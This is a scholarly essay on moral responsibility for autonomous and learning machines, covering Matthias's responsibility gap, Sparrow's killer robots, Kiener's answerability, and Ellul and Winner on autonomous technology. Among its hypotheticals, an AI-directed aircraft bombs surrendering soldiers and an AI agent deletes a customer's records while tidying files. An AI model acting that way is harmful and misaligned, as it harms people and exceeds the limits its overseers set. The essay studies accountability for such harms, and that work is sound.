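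Hooker (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, a later version of which was co-written with Tae Wan Kim. For Hooker, behaviour is autonomous if it can be explained both by causes and by reasons that the agent could give. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by causes. When a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, nerve signals cause his behaviour, but he can also give a reason for it, since people have told him that it works.

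A household robot could pass this test. Hooker imagines one that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when asked why, explains that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. If it can regularly give such reasons, its owner can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if she knows the program well enough to predict everything it does. Hooker also sees no threat to autonomy in engineers choosing the robot's goals in advance, because "nature and society do the same to us."

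Beth's case is awkward for Hooker. After the brainwashing she can give coherent reasons for her long days in the office, so she passes the test as easily as Ann. Yet most people would say the dean took something from her, and her new way of life is less her own than the old one.

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also faces a difficulty. They say that compulsion need not come from another person, in which case evolution may have compelled human beings, who are born with hunger, fear and a need for company that they cannot simply discard. The mercenary's son seems to differ from a robot with a single fixed objective in that he could later use some of his values to criticise others. A robot with several objectives, each of which it could revise in the light of the rest, would be harder to tell apart from him. The argument therefore works well against machines with one unchangeable goal, but it does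 not show that engineering rules out moral autonomy in every possible machine.

Both conclusions leave people involved at the start, since Hooker's engineers still choose the robot's goals. The disagreement matters more for what people may do to the robot afterwards. Hooker thinks an owner may install a fix that stops it from wrecking the furniture, because this blocks only unethical behaviour. But in his view she may not lock it in a closet during her holiday if it has behaved properly, or throw it away because she wants a new one. If he is right, people would need to justify some of the limits that the constraint account assumes they are free to set.

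Hooker is closer to Johnson on responsibility itself than one might expect. He calls the question of whether the designer or the robot is really to blame a "nonproblem", and recommends whatever encourages good behaviour, which may include strict liability for designers.

### The problem of many hands

If machines cannot answer for harm, people must, and the constraint account identifies many of them: designers, testers, managers, buyers, regulators, trainers and operators. One objection is that when responsibility is spread so widely, nobody may end up responsible. Critics have seldom raised this objection against Noorman and Johnson by name, but the concern predates their papers. Helen Nissenbaum described the problem in the 1990s as one of the barriers to accountability in computing.

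The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as a more recent case than the Therac-25. Investigators found design errors, human mistakes, inadequate training and problems in organisational culture.

Involving more people can also make each of them less likely to act. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after its crew mistook it for a military aircraft. Two other warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly, but they did not dispute the cruiser's identification because their captains thought its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they lacked. An officer on one of those ships later recalled that they had nicknamed the cruiser "Robocruiser".

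Hakli and Mäkelä state the objection in its most general form in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. When a learning machine makes a decision, no individual may have the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, and treating the individuals as a group does not help if the group lacks them too. They also reject assigning part of the responsibility to the machine, arguing that if a robot cannot be a moral agent by itself, it cannot bear a share as a member of a team.

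Noorman and Johnson can reply that a company decides to release the machine knowing that it cannot foresee every accident. Whether the company is to blame depends on how large the risk was and what the company did about it, so this reply justifies blame for some unforeseen accidents but not necessarily all.

Nissenbaum's own answer was to distinguish accountability from liability. People tend to stop looking for someone liable once they have found a person to pay, and they then excuse everyone else. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, and one person's share does not reduce another's. She thought organisations could build a culture of accountability, but that several habits worked against it, including accepting bugs as a natural part of large programs and blaming "the computer" when something went wrong.

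The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn discusses a case that shows why such a culture has to reach people who think their part is purely technical. A programmer had to write code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. He solved the problem he had been set and did not consider that someone might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height while a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient. Gotterbarn thinks that the programmer had a duty to consider this, whatever the law required. If someone had asked where the patient would be before the software went into use, that would have mattered more than knowing afterwards who was to blame.

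Responsibility can also fall mostly on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The press and the public tend to blame the nearest human, such as a pilot, who may have had little control, and to overlook those who designed or bought the system. This is a problem for Noorman's view, in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, that people negotiate who is responsible, because a manufacturer with lawyers is in a better position to negotiate than a technician. The theory can explain how the blame was assigned, but judging the result unfair requires a separate standard of fairness.

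### Tools, partners and future machines

David Gunkel, a philosopher of communication and technology, objects to the whole idea of machines as instruments of human purposes, which he calls the instrumental theory. He counts Johnson among its defenders. On this theory, a computer is morally like a hammer, and whoever uses it is responsible for the result. Gunkel thinks that autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots all make this theory harder to defend. One response, which he calls "instrumentalism 2.0", is to insist that even these new machines are only tools. Others are to build ethics into the machines or to divide responsibility between humans and machines. He finds difficulties in each.

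His challenge combines two complaints. One is that the account describes the machines of the past. Andreas Matthias had already argued that makers lose control over machines that learn. Johnson anticipated the complaint in her 2006 paper, writing that even very independent computers of the future will be "products (direct or indirect)" of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. That is probably true, but the word "indirect" weakens it. Traffic jams are also indirect products of human decisions, but nobody decides where they will form. To show that people limit future machines, a defender of the account needs evidence that people will keep control of them, as well as evidence that they have human origins.

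The other complaint is that the account is too centred on human beings. Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh have questioned the assumption that only humans, or beings very like them, deserve moral consideration. Coeckelbergh suggests that moral standing grows out of relations, such as how people live with and talk to a robot, and that philosophers should not try to determine it from the robot's inner properties. The complaint bears more on whether people can wrong a machine than on whether the machine can answer for harm. Someone could accept it, treat a companion robot with care, and still hold the manufacturer liable for damage the robot causes.

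A milder version of the complaint is that people do not have all the influence. In *Artifacts as Social Agents*, Brey (2005) contrasts realists, who think that objects have powers of their own, with social constructivists, who think those powers come entirely from how people interpret the objects. Some hotels attach a heavy weight to their keys so that guests will hand them in before going out. This works because the weight is a nuisance in the pocket. The plain, hard benches where servants and tradesmen waited in Victorian hallways reminded them of their low status, but only because people at the time associated plain furniture with the lower classes. Brey concludes that neither theory is satisfactory as a general account.

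Peter-Paul Verbeek likewise finds the agency of the user, the designer and the artefact in every human action, and thinks the artefact's part cannot be reduced to what the user and designer intended. Johnson could accept much of this, since she too wants to evaluate the artefact. They differ mainly over whether to call the artefact's contribution agency.

In 2018 Sven Nyholm proposed an alternative that keeps the word. He thinks it makes sense to attribute fairly sophisticated agency to automated cars and military robots, which pursue goals and adjust to their surroundings. In his view, they work in collaboration with humans, who start, supervise and manage what they do, and it is a mistake to picture them as acting alone. Responsibility for a crash therefore depends, he thinks, on who was in charge of the collaboration, much as it would with a senior and a junior colleague.

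Like Noorman and Johnson, Nyholm sees much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists do. His view has the advantage that he doesn't have to deny that an automated car acts when it changes lanes, which seems obvious to many people who watch it. But his view is vulnerable to the same evidence as theirs. If a supervisor cannot follow what the machine is doing, or has too little time to step in, she is in charge in name only, and calling this a collaboration does not give her more control.

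### Bounded autonomy

Other researchers have reached the idea that people set the limits of machine autonomy independently of Noorman and Johnson. Schraagen, for example, does not cite them in his chapter on bounded autonomy. He starts from a demanding definition by the engineer David Kaber, which counts a system as autonomous only if it can keep functioning in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals. No present weapon meets this definition. By contrast, the Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. That includes ship defence guns from the 1970s that used no AI.

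Schraagen avoids the choice by treating autonomy as always partial. He distinguishes platform autonomy, what a weapon does by itself after activation, from mission autonomy, which covers what it should do and within which constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them, who choose targets, write rules, and test the weapon. The Harpy, for example, is a munition that circles over an area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. Although no human picks the particular radar, people set the criteria in advance.

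The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that people may still need to control a weapon after activating it, even if they had control beforehand. Programmers may instruct a weapon to attack enemy fighters, yet it may later be unclear why it chose one person over another. Schraagen answers that such a weapon would not have been tested properly, and that commanders would neither trust nor accept it. His case therefore depends on what armies actually accept. He himself mentions reports that Ukraine has used drones that find and attack military objects on their own, and notes that battlefield developments have their own momentum.

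The complaint about past machines also applies to him. He used self-driving cars to show that full autonomy is always "just around the corner", because companies had spent more than $100 billion on them with few results. Companies now carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. The taxis keep to approved areas, as the idea of bounded autonomy would suggest, but those limits have widened considerably since he wrote.

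In 2026 Nathan Wood defended weapons that people restrict before use, with an argument structured much like Schraagen's, and Elena Popa has argued that human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent. The central idea is therefore more widely held than one would guess from the 47 citations, though largely by people who reached it independently of the account.

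## The view that learning machines escape their makers' control

The main challenge to the constraint account comes from learning machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of these machines lose the control that would make it fair to blame them for what the machines do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Much of the later writing on responsibility gaps responds to one or both arguments.

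### Losing control by degrees

Matthias thinks people know roughly who is responsible for what when an ordinary machine is involved. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves and, through the operating manual, passes control to the user, who can then predict what it will do. The same is true of a candle, though its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

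Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it then falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also gives everyday examples. A lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

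His argument has these steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose another course.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use, in response to surroundings that its makers did not choose.
3. For a growing class of its actions, neither the makers nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent what it does, and nobody else is better placed.
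4. So nobody can fairly take responsibility for those actions.

Matthias adds that people will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot manage tasks such as traffic control or exploring planets.

How much control the makers lose depends on the kind of program. In conventional software the programmer writes every statement, and anyone who can read the code can find an error and correct it. An expert system, such as a program that diagnoses engine faults, stores its knowledge as explicit rules. The software, not the programmer, determines which rules to apply and in what order, but the programmer can still read and change any rule.

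A neural network has no such list of rules. Training adjusts the strengths of many connections until the network's outputs match the examples, and what it has learned is spread across those numbers. Its makers can test it with new inputs, but they can't look inside to find out what it failed to learn. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and keeps those that score well, removes another safeguard if the machine goes on learning in use. When a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, for example, the lifts have to learn to wait there and then unlearn it afterwards. The maker must allow some mistakes while they learn, and a test done in March may not describe how the lifts behave in June.

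In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, discards the ones that fail and recombines the rest until it produces working code that no person wrote. Matthias also discusses autonomous agents, which are software or robots that move about and act without supervision. Their makers may not learn of a fault until long after it has done harm. Over the course of this development, he writes, the programmer changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

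Today's language models fit this description only in part. Developers usually fix a model's connections before release, so most models don't rewrite their own rules during use the way the lift does. But researchers can only partly interpret these neural networks, and what the models do depends on the text and tools they encounter. Developers may therefore be unable to predict a particular action even after the learning has stopped.

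Makers can often predict how a machine will perform on average, and Matthias considers whether this is enough to settle who is responsible for what it does. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias thinks this doesn't help decide who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that any one lift will perform that well. That seems too strict. A surgeon who can't say which of her patients will die can still deserve blame for operating when the odds were bad, because she controlled the risk, if not the outcome. Matthias's argument requires control over the particular outcome, and many of the replies to him in effect say that control over the risk is enough.

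### A war crime with nobody to try

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a crewless aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

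Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and their families have nobody to ask why they died. He first considers the programmers of an autonomous weapon, who are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army took on the risk. A weapon that learns may also act more on its experience than on their code, and blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

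Sparrow accepts that commanding officers are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, just as they already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But he thinks it would be unfair to punish an officer for the actions of a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

The only remaining candidate is the machine. To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering that could move others to sympathy. If engineers built a machine that could suffer like this, its destruction would be as serious as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve little.

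Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that no adult fully controls them but not mature enough to deserve punishment. His objection applies even if the weapons are reliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a time, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link.

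The comparison with children helps Sparrow less than it appears to. An adult who arms a young child and sends him to fight commits a serious crime, and the child's independence doesn't make it less serious. Sparrow could answer that the adult is guilty of using the child, but not of the particular killing. But this assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, which is doubtful even for people with full moral autonomy. A general who orders a massacre is guilty along with the soldiers who chose to obey. Hellström observes in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* that a superior need not lose whatever responsibility a subordinate takes on.

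But the general ordered the massacre, while Sparrow's officer never ordered anyone to bomb prisoners. Sparrow's argument still holds for an officer who had no good reason to expect such an attack.

### The decision to use the machine

Johnson replied to both philosophers that a gap would come from human decisions and not from the technology. She objected that they seem to think each technical advance leads to the next by its own logic.

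The complaint fits Matthias better than Sparrow. Matthias says that giving up learning machines is not a realistic option. Sparrow expects strong pressure to use autonomous weapons, but he concludes that armies should not deploy them, which implies that armies have a choice.

Matthias also anticipated part of Johnson's reply. In a footnote he grants that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of lift without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". Johnson's reply shows that there will be people who can be questioned about the decision to sell. But if they tested the lift, warned its buyers and had good reason to think the benefits were worth the risk, questioning them will not reveal any fault.

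Armies already have rules for holding people responsible for actions they did not control at the time. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command distributes responsibility among its levels and limits the autonomy of those within it. If a weapon operated inside this system, its creators and its military and civilian superiors would be responsible for what it did.

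Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that delegating a task does not transfer responsibility for it. Filler's example is a captain whom the US Navy relieves of command after her ship is in a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin at the time. Filler attributes any gap in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Better records do not close such a gap by themselves. An AI system may log the information it used and the options it rejected more fully than a frightened soldier could remember them, but the log is only evidence, and a person still has to answer for what it contains.

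Filler also holds that a commander can be at fault for a weapon's unpredictability. The law of war requires commanders to foresee, within reason, the effects of their weapons, so an officer who uses a system in a setting where nobody can reliably understand it has already done wrong. This is probably the best answer to Sparrow, because it blames the officer for something she could control.

But it covers fewer cases than it seems to. By Filler's own account, the Navy removes leaders who fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, rather than punishing leaders for every failure. If an officer understood the weapon well and restricted it sensibly, and it still bombed surrendering soldiers, this rule gives no reason to call her guilty. Civilian life also has few chains of command as strict as the Navy's. The owner of a robot dog has some authority over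 it, but nobody trained or appointed him to command it.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that someone should agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This removes much of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, because the officer accepted the terms knowingly. But agreeing to take the blame for the machine's actions does not make the officer guilty of them, any more than taking the blame for a friend's offence would.

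In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task to the machine. Porter means responsibility in the sense of attributability, which is roughly that an act belongs to a person and reflects on them. This is a weaker claim than saying they are guilty, since a careful decision to delegate can reflect well on someone even when the result is bad.

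### Someone to pay and someone to blame

Other philosophers deny that responsibility always requires control. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, agree with Matthias that people's ability to predict learning robots is limited. A robot can learn successfully only if certain background assumptions are true, such as that tomorrow's conditions will resemble today's, and these assumptions are always partly guesswork. But, as Johnson reports, Santoro and colleagues point out that societies already hold people responsible for some things they could not control. Under strict liability, for example, the robot dog's manufacturer would have to pay for the child's treatment however careful it had been.

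According to Johnson's summary of *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues think that taking responsibility for dangerous products is part of an engineer's professional duty, and that an engineer who tried to avoid it would seriously breach professional standards.

Strict liability answers the legal half of Matthias's argument that learning machines undermine both moral responsibility and legal liability. A legislature can make whoever profits from a machine pay for the damage, and Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways of spreading losses. Strict liability doesn't settle who is to blame, because it applies without proof that anyone did wrong. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* accordingly describes the problem Matthias identified as a risk of gaps in moral culpability, which is only one kind of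 responsibility.

Professional duty is closer to blame, but mainly when an engineer has neglected it. If she never tested how the dog behaves near children, she was negligent, and Matthias never claimed that there is a responsibility gap in cases of negligence. If she did everything her profession requires, she may owe the family an explanation and some help preventing another accident, but it would be odd to say she deserves punishment.

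The difference between payment and blame matters in practice. Some victims mainly want their costs covered, while others want someone to admit having done wrong, which an insurer's payment does not provide. A company may treat compensation that is small compared with its profits as a running cost and leave the machine as it is, whereas its managers could lose their jobs after a finding of fault.

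Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call knowledge and control a red herring in this debate. Evidence from the cognitive sciences suggests that people often lack knowledge of their own behaviour and control over it, but they still hold one another responsible. On this view, Matthias demands more of the makers of learning machines than people demand of one another in ordinary life. The comparison is limited, however, because someone who loses his temper without quite knowing why still does the shouting himself, whereas the makers of the robot dog were not present when it ran into the child.

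### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes a kind of responsibility that falls between having to pay compensation and deserving blame. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be callous. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he explains what happened, assures them that he took care and acknowledges his part in it.

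Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable in this sense if they caused a harm and were obliged to guard against harms of that type, whether or not they were at fault. Under strict liability, a company owes the same even if it shows that it took care. The lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to answer for the harm.

His argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but could not, now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver had a duty to avoid hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

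Kiener applies the idea to an autonomous vehicle. Carol has designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has bought tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the crash. So are the testers, regulators and consultants who contributed to it, although some may have a stronger duty to answer than others. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash, but never came into operation, is not answerable. In Kiener's view, responsibility is abundant, and the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people.

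The same test can be applied to software agents. Suppose that an AI agent tidying a company's files overnight deletes a customer's records. The developer, the company and the employee who wrote the instructions all helped to cause the loss, and they can owe the customer an answer even if none of them foresaw the deletion. It is less clear what each of them was obliged to guard against. People know roughly what a lorry driver must do to avoid accidents, but they have not yet settled what a careful user of an AI agent does. Kiener's test will give uncertain results where responsibility practices are this new.

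Kiener answers part of Matthias's argument. Matthias says that calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs or that others may rightly resent or praise her. Carol can explain herself, but nothing in Kiener's account implies that anyone may resent her if she was careful. Some philosophers, including David Shoemaker, would not go as far as Kiener, because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident reflects nothing about his. The problem of many hands also remains, since a family might hear a dozen people explain truthfully that they did their best and conclude that nobody was responsible.

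### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard doubts that machines leave a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If harm involving a machine can be traced to a human, that person is responsible. If it cannot, and machines are not things people can sensibly blame, there is no suitable target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. After an earthquake, for instance, nobody thinks morality is incomplete because there is no culprit.

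Matthias could accept most of this. He had already said that society blames nobody for some accidents, and he worried that learning machines would make such cases much more common. Unlike earthquakes, these machines have makers who earn money from them. Even if Tigard is right that "gap" is the wrong word, more and more people may suffer injuries for which they can blame no one. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility might apply to some machines. That would reduce the number of such cases, but it depends on the disputed claim that a machine can be responsible for anything.

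Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome, because certain choices are tragic and a machine could relieve people of the burden of making them. Filler takes nearly the opposite view of war, arguing that leaders who decide to kill, even for good reasons, should feel the moral weight of it, and that AI can become a "moral car wash" that lets them experience violence as technically authorised. Yet Filler does not advise commanders to avoid AI. An officer who chooses a more predictable human process over a more precise AI system may cause civilian deaths she could have avoided, and she is responsible for those too. This is hard to reconcile with Filler's remark elsewhere that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

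People may start to blame the machines, whatever philosophers conclude. Hellström expects them to do so more as robots gain what he calls autonomous power, the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can manage on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous but has little of this power, because all it can do is explode. He cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors in stories about radiation treatment and job applications. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human to confirm. Kim and Hinds also found that people blame robots less when the robots explain their behaviour.

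Hellström stresses that people's inclination to blame robots does not justify blaming them, and he suggests that designers use findings about this inclination to discourage it. But he thinks it might make sense to "punish" a robot that learns from praise and blame. By Sparrow's standard, this would be training rather than punishment, because the robot need not suffer.

Hellström also suggests that a society could jointly accept the risk of unpredictable robots, as it does with road traffic. People die partly because of where governments set speed limits, and hardly anyone blames the officials who set them. But those officials can lower the limits when too many people die. Blaming the robot threatens the constraint account more than jointly accepting the risk does, because it would ease the pressure on manufacturers that Johnson wants to keep up.

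## The view that technology follows its own course

The disputes over learning machines concern particular devices, such as a lift or a weapon, but an older argument concerns technology as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, it goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans all machines for fear that they will keep improving until they replace humankind. Jacques Ellul gave the argument its best-known form in the twentieth century. He held that people can control every single machine and still have no control over where technology is taking them.

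This challenge differs from Matthias's and Sparrow's. The constraint account could be right that people give each robot its purpose and still be misleading if those people had no real choice about the purposes.

### Ellul's laws of technique

Ellul's book appeared in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. It is about what he called technique, meaning any method that people have worked out rationally to get the most efficient result. An assembly line is technique, and so are a filing system, an advertising campaign and a training plan for athletes. Ellul wrote that technique "has become autonomous". He meant that it develops according to its own laws, whatever the politics or morals of the society around it.

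One of Ellul's reasons is that choosing between methods has become automatic. Suppose a hospital compares two scheduling programs, and one fits in 40 patients a day and the other 30. Ellul thinks the manager who picks the first isn't really making a choice, because the figures determine the result, and a machine could have done her job.

Ellul also argues that techniques join up, using electricity as his example. Separate local networks can survive for a time, but separation is expensive, makes it hard to route the lines and causes technical difficulties, so all the engineers ask for them to be connected. Larger networks need more planning, and eventually only the state can coordinate them all.

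Ellul also thought that people had stopped examining their ends. They still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but they treat these as settled and put their effort into finding better means. If they don't want what industry is ready to produce, advertisers teach them to want it.

The view that technology follows its own course does not require machines to have wills. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, points out that in Ellul's account people desire, decide and act at every step, and that technique advances only by satisfying social needs. Hardly anyone has held the extreme view that people have no influence. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, suggests that its purest representative may be Theodore Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs to scientists and others, though he still thought people were capable of one free act, a revolution against technology.

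Ellul's argument is weakest in its use of the word "efficient". Efficiency is output for a given input, and someone has to decide which outputs count. The scheduling program that fits in only 30 patients may leave nurses time to notice when a patient is getting worse. If the hospital counts missed diagnoses, that program could be the more efficient one. Ellul could answer that hospitals count whatever is easiest to count. That is often true, but it is not much like a law, because it is a bad habit that some hospitals have broken.

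The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that writers in this tradition tend to treat technology as a black box. Noorman and Johnson complained that people treat a robot's autonomy the same way.

### Snowmobiles and drift

Winner kept much of Ellul's worry but wanted to explain it through ordinary events. One process he describes is technological drift, in which many people make sensible choices whose combined result nobody intended.

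His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders saw that it was faster than skis and sledges and began using snowmobiles to round up their reindeer. They no longer had to stay with the animals through the winter, so tame reindeer went wild and could be caught only with more snowmobiles. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. The machines were also expensive to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. A society that had been highly egalitarian soon had clear winners and losers.

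Each family that bought a snowmobile knew what it was for and got what they wanted from it, but none of them chose the resulting inequality. Winner thinks interest groups are little help in such cases, because people usually learn that their interests are at stake only after the change has happened. He also calls unintended consequences "not not intended", because inventors and governments seldom plan to prevent side effects and tend to hope for good ones. In a sense, they have agreed to the drift.

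Drift is real, but it is weak evidence that technology has a course of its own. As Buzzoni reports, the political scientist Bruce Bimber thinks accounts based on unintended consequences are neither technological nor deterministic. A new tax or a marriage can also have effects that nobody foresaw. Winner himself traces the idea of unintended consequences back to a poem by Solon of Athens. He also admits that people could have predicted and addressed many of the side effects that societies complain about, such as noise in cities.

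The snowmobile's lesson for the constraint account is that a purpose limits what people use a machine for, but not the consequences of using it.

### Means that need further means

Winner introduces the technological imperative by noting that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them. A technology works only under certain conditions, so people who adopt it have to provide those conditions and whatever those conditions require in turn. A car needs fuel, repair shops and roads. In the industrial revolution, textile machines increased the demand for coal and iron, and moving the coal and iron created a demand for railways, which used more of both.

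The imperative is conditional, since nobody has to build roads unless they want to use cars. But once people depend on a technology for food or heat, refusing to supply what it needs looks irresponsible or mad. Winner compares this to having a child, which also commits people to a long series of later actions they can't fully foresee.

The imperative matters here because some of the later actions are changes to norms. A warehouse that buys robots may have to level its floors, repaint its aisles and forbid staff to walk where they used to. The new rule keeps the robots in certain aisles, but it limits the staff more, and the managers wrote it so that the robots could work. The constraint account describes norms as limits on machines, but some norms help machines operate.

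### When the ends change to fit the means

Winner's most original idea is reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." He thinks that people in large technical organisations often decide what they want based on the tools they have, instead of choosing tools to suit their goals.

He gives the example of college entrance tests in the United States. Computers could mark only answers given by filling in squares on a sheet, so the tests measured what students could show that way. High-school students then spent much of their last year practising for them. An official of the testing organisation reported that, according to teachers, schools wouldn't value writing if the tests didn't include it. The schools had wanted a convenient way to find out whether students were well educated, but came to treat a good score as the education itself.

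Whole organisations can do the same. After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA had achieved its purpose but still had its engineers, contractors and launch sites. It proposed a space shuttle, flights to other planets and even colonies on asteroids. Winner thinks the underlying argument was always that the team must not be broken up. He also describes organisations that control their markets, influence their regulators, create demand for their products or discover a crisis that only they can solve. In the 1970s, American power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy shortage.

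Winner often writes as if "the system" wanted things, but he explains that he means a sociotechnical system, which includes people who think and act. He does not say that reverse adaptation always happens or is always bad.

This argument is nevertheless his most serious challenge to the constraint account, which starts from human purposes. A purpose can limit a machine only if it would sometimes lead people to refuse what the machine offers. The owner of a robot vacuum wants clean floors. If the vacuum keeps catching on a thick rug, she might decide it isn't good enough and get out a broom. Or she might throw away the rug, and later choose her furniture by whether the vacuum fits underneath. The vacuum serves a human purpose either way, but in the second case that purpose no longer limits it.

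Noorman and Johnson could reply that the owner still decides, which is true and keeps her responsible for the rug. But if every purpose counts as a limit, including those that people adopt because the machine is there, the claim that human purposes limit machines can never be false and is largely uninformative. The account needs cases in which people keep a purpose even though a machine, or the organisation behind it, would do better if they gave it up.

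There are such cases, including one of Winner's own. He lists the SST, an American supersonic airliner, among the projects that aerospace firms promoted because they needed the work. Congress stopped paying for it in 1971, and it never flew. NASA got its shuttle, but not the asteroid colonies or astronauts on Mars, and its share of the federal budget fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% ten years later. Winner argues persuasively that organisations try to find new purposes for themselves, but his examples don't establish how often they succeed.

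### Bicycles, power stations and boilers

Historians and sociologists later gathered a lot of evidence against the idea that technology follows its own logic, and Johnson draws on this kind of work. The classic example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984).

In the 1870s the usual bicycle had an enormous front wheel. The pedals turned that wheel directly, so a bigger wheel meant a faster ride. Athletic young men liked it, partly because it was risky. Older men, and many women, who had to ride in long skirts, found it simply dangerous. Pinch and Bijker say that these groups in effect saw two different machines, and each wanted different improvements. The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem and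 laughed at the tyre, but they accepted it as a way of going faster after riders using it began to win races. By the end of the 1890s the low bicycle with a chain and air tyres had become standard.

For twenty years people disagreed about what a bicycle should be good at, and until they settled that, no design could win by being the best. This is a strong objection to Ellul's claim that efficiency determines our choices.

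It is less effective against Winner. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he objected that such histories study the groups who helped shape a design, overlook those who had no say, and give little attention to what the technology did to people afterwards. The Skolt families who lost their herds, for example, had no part in designing the snowmobile. Bicycles were also cheap and made by many small firms, so a rider who disliked one could buy another, but few people can switch to a different power grid.

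In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compares how power grids developed in several cities between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in Berlin and London worked with the same physics, but before the First World War a single company dominated Berlin's supply, while London had more than sixty suppliers using many different voltages and frequencies, largely because local authorities guarded their independence. This counts against Ellul's own example, though not completely, since Britain had built a national grid by the mid-1930s. The engineers had good reasons to connect the networks, but politics determined how long it took and who was in charge.

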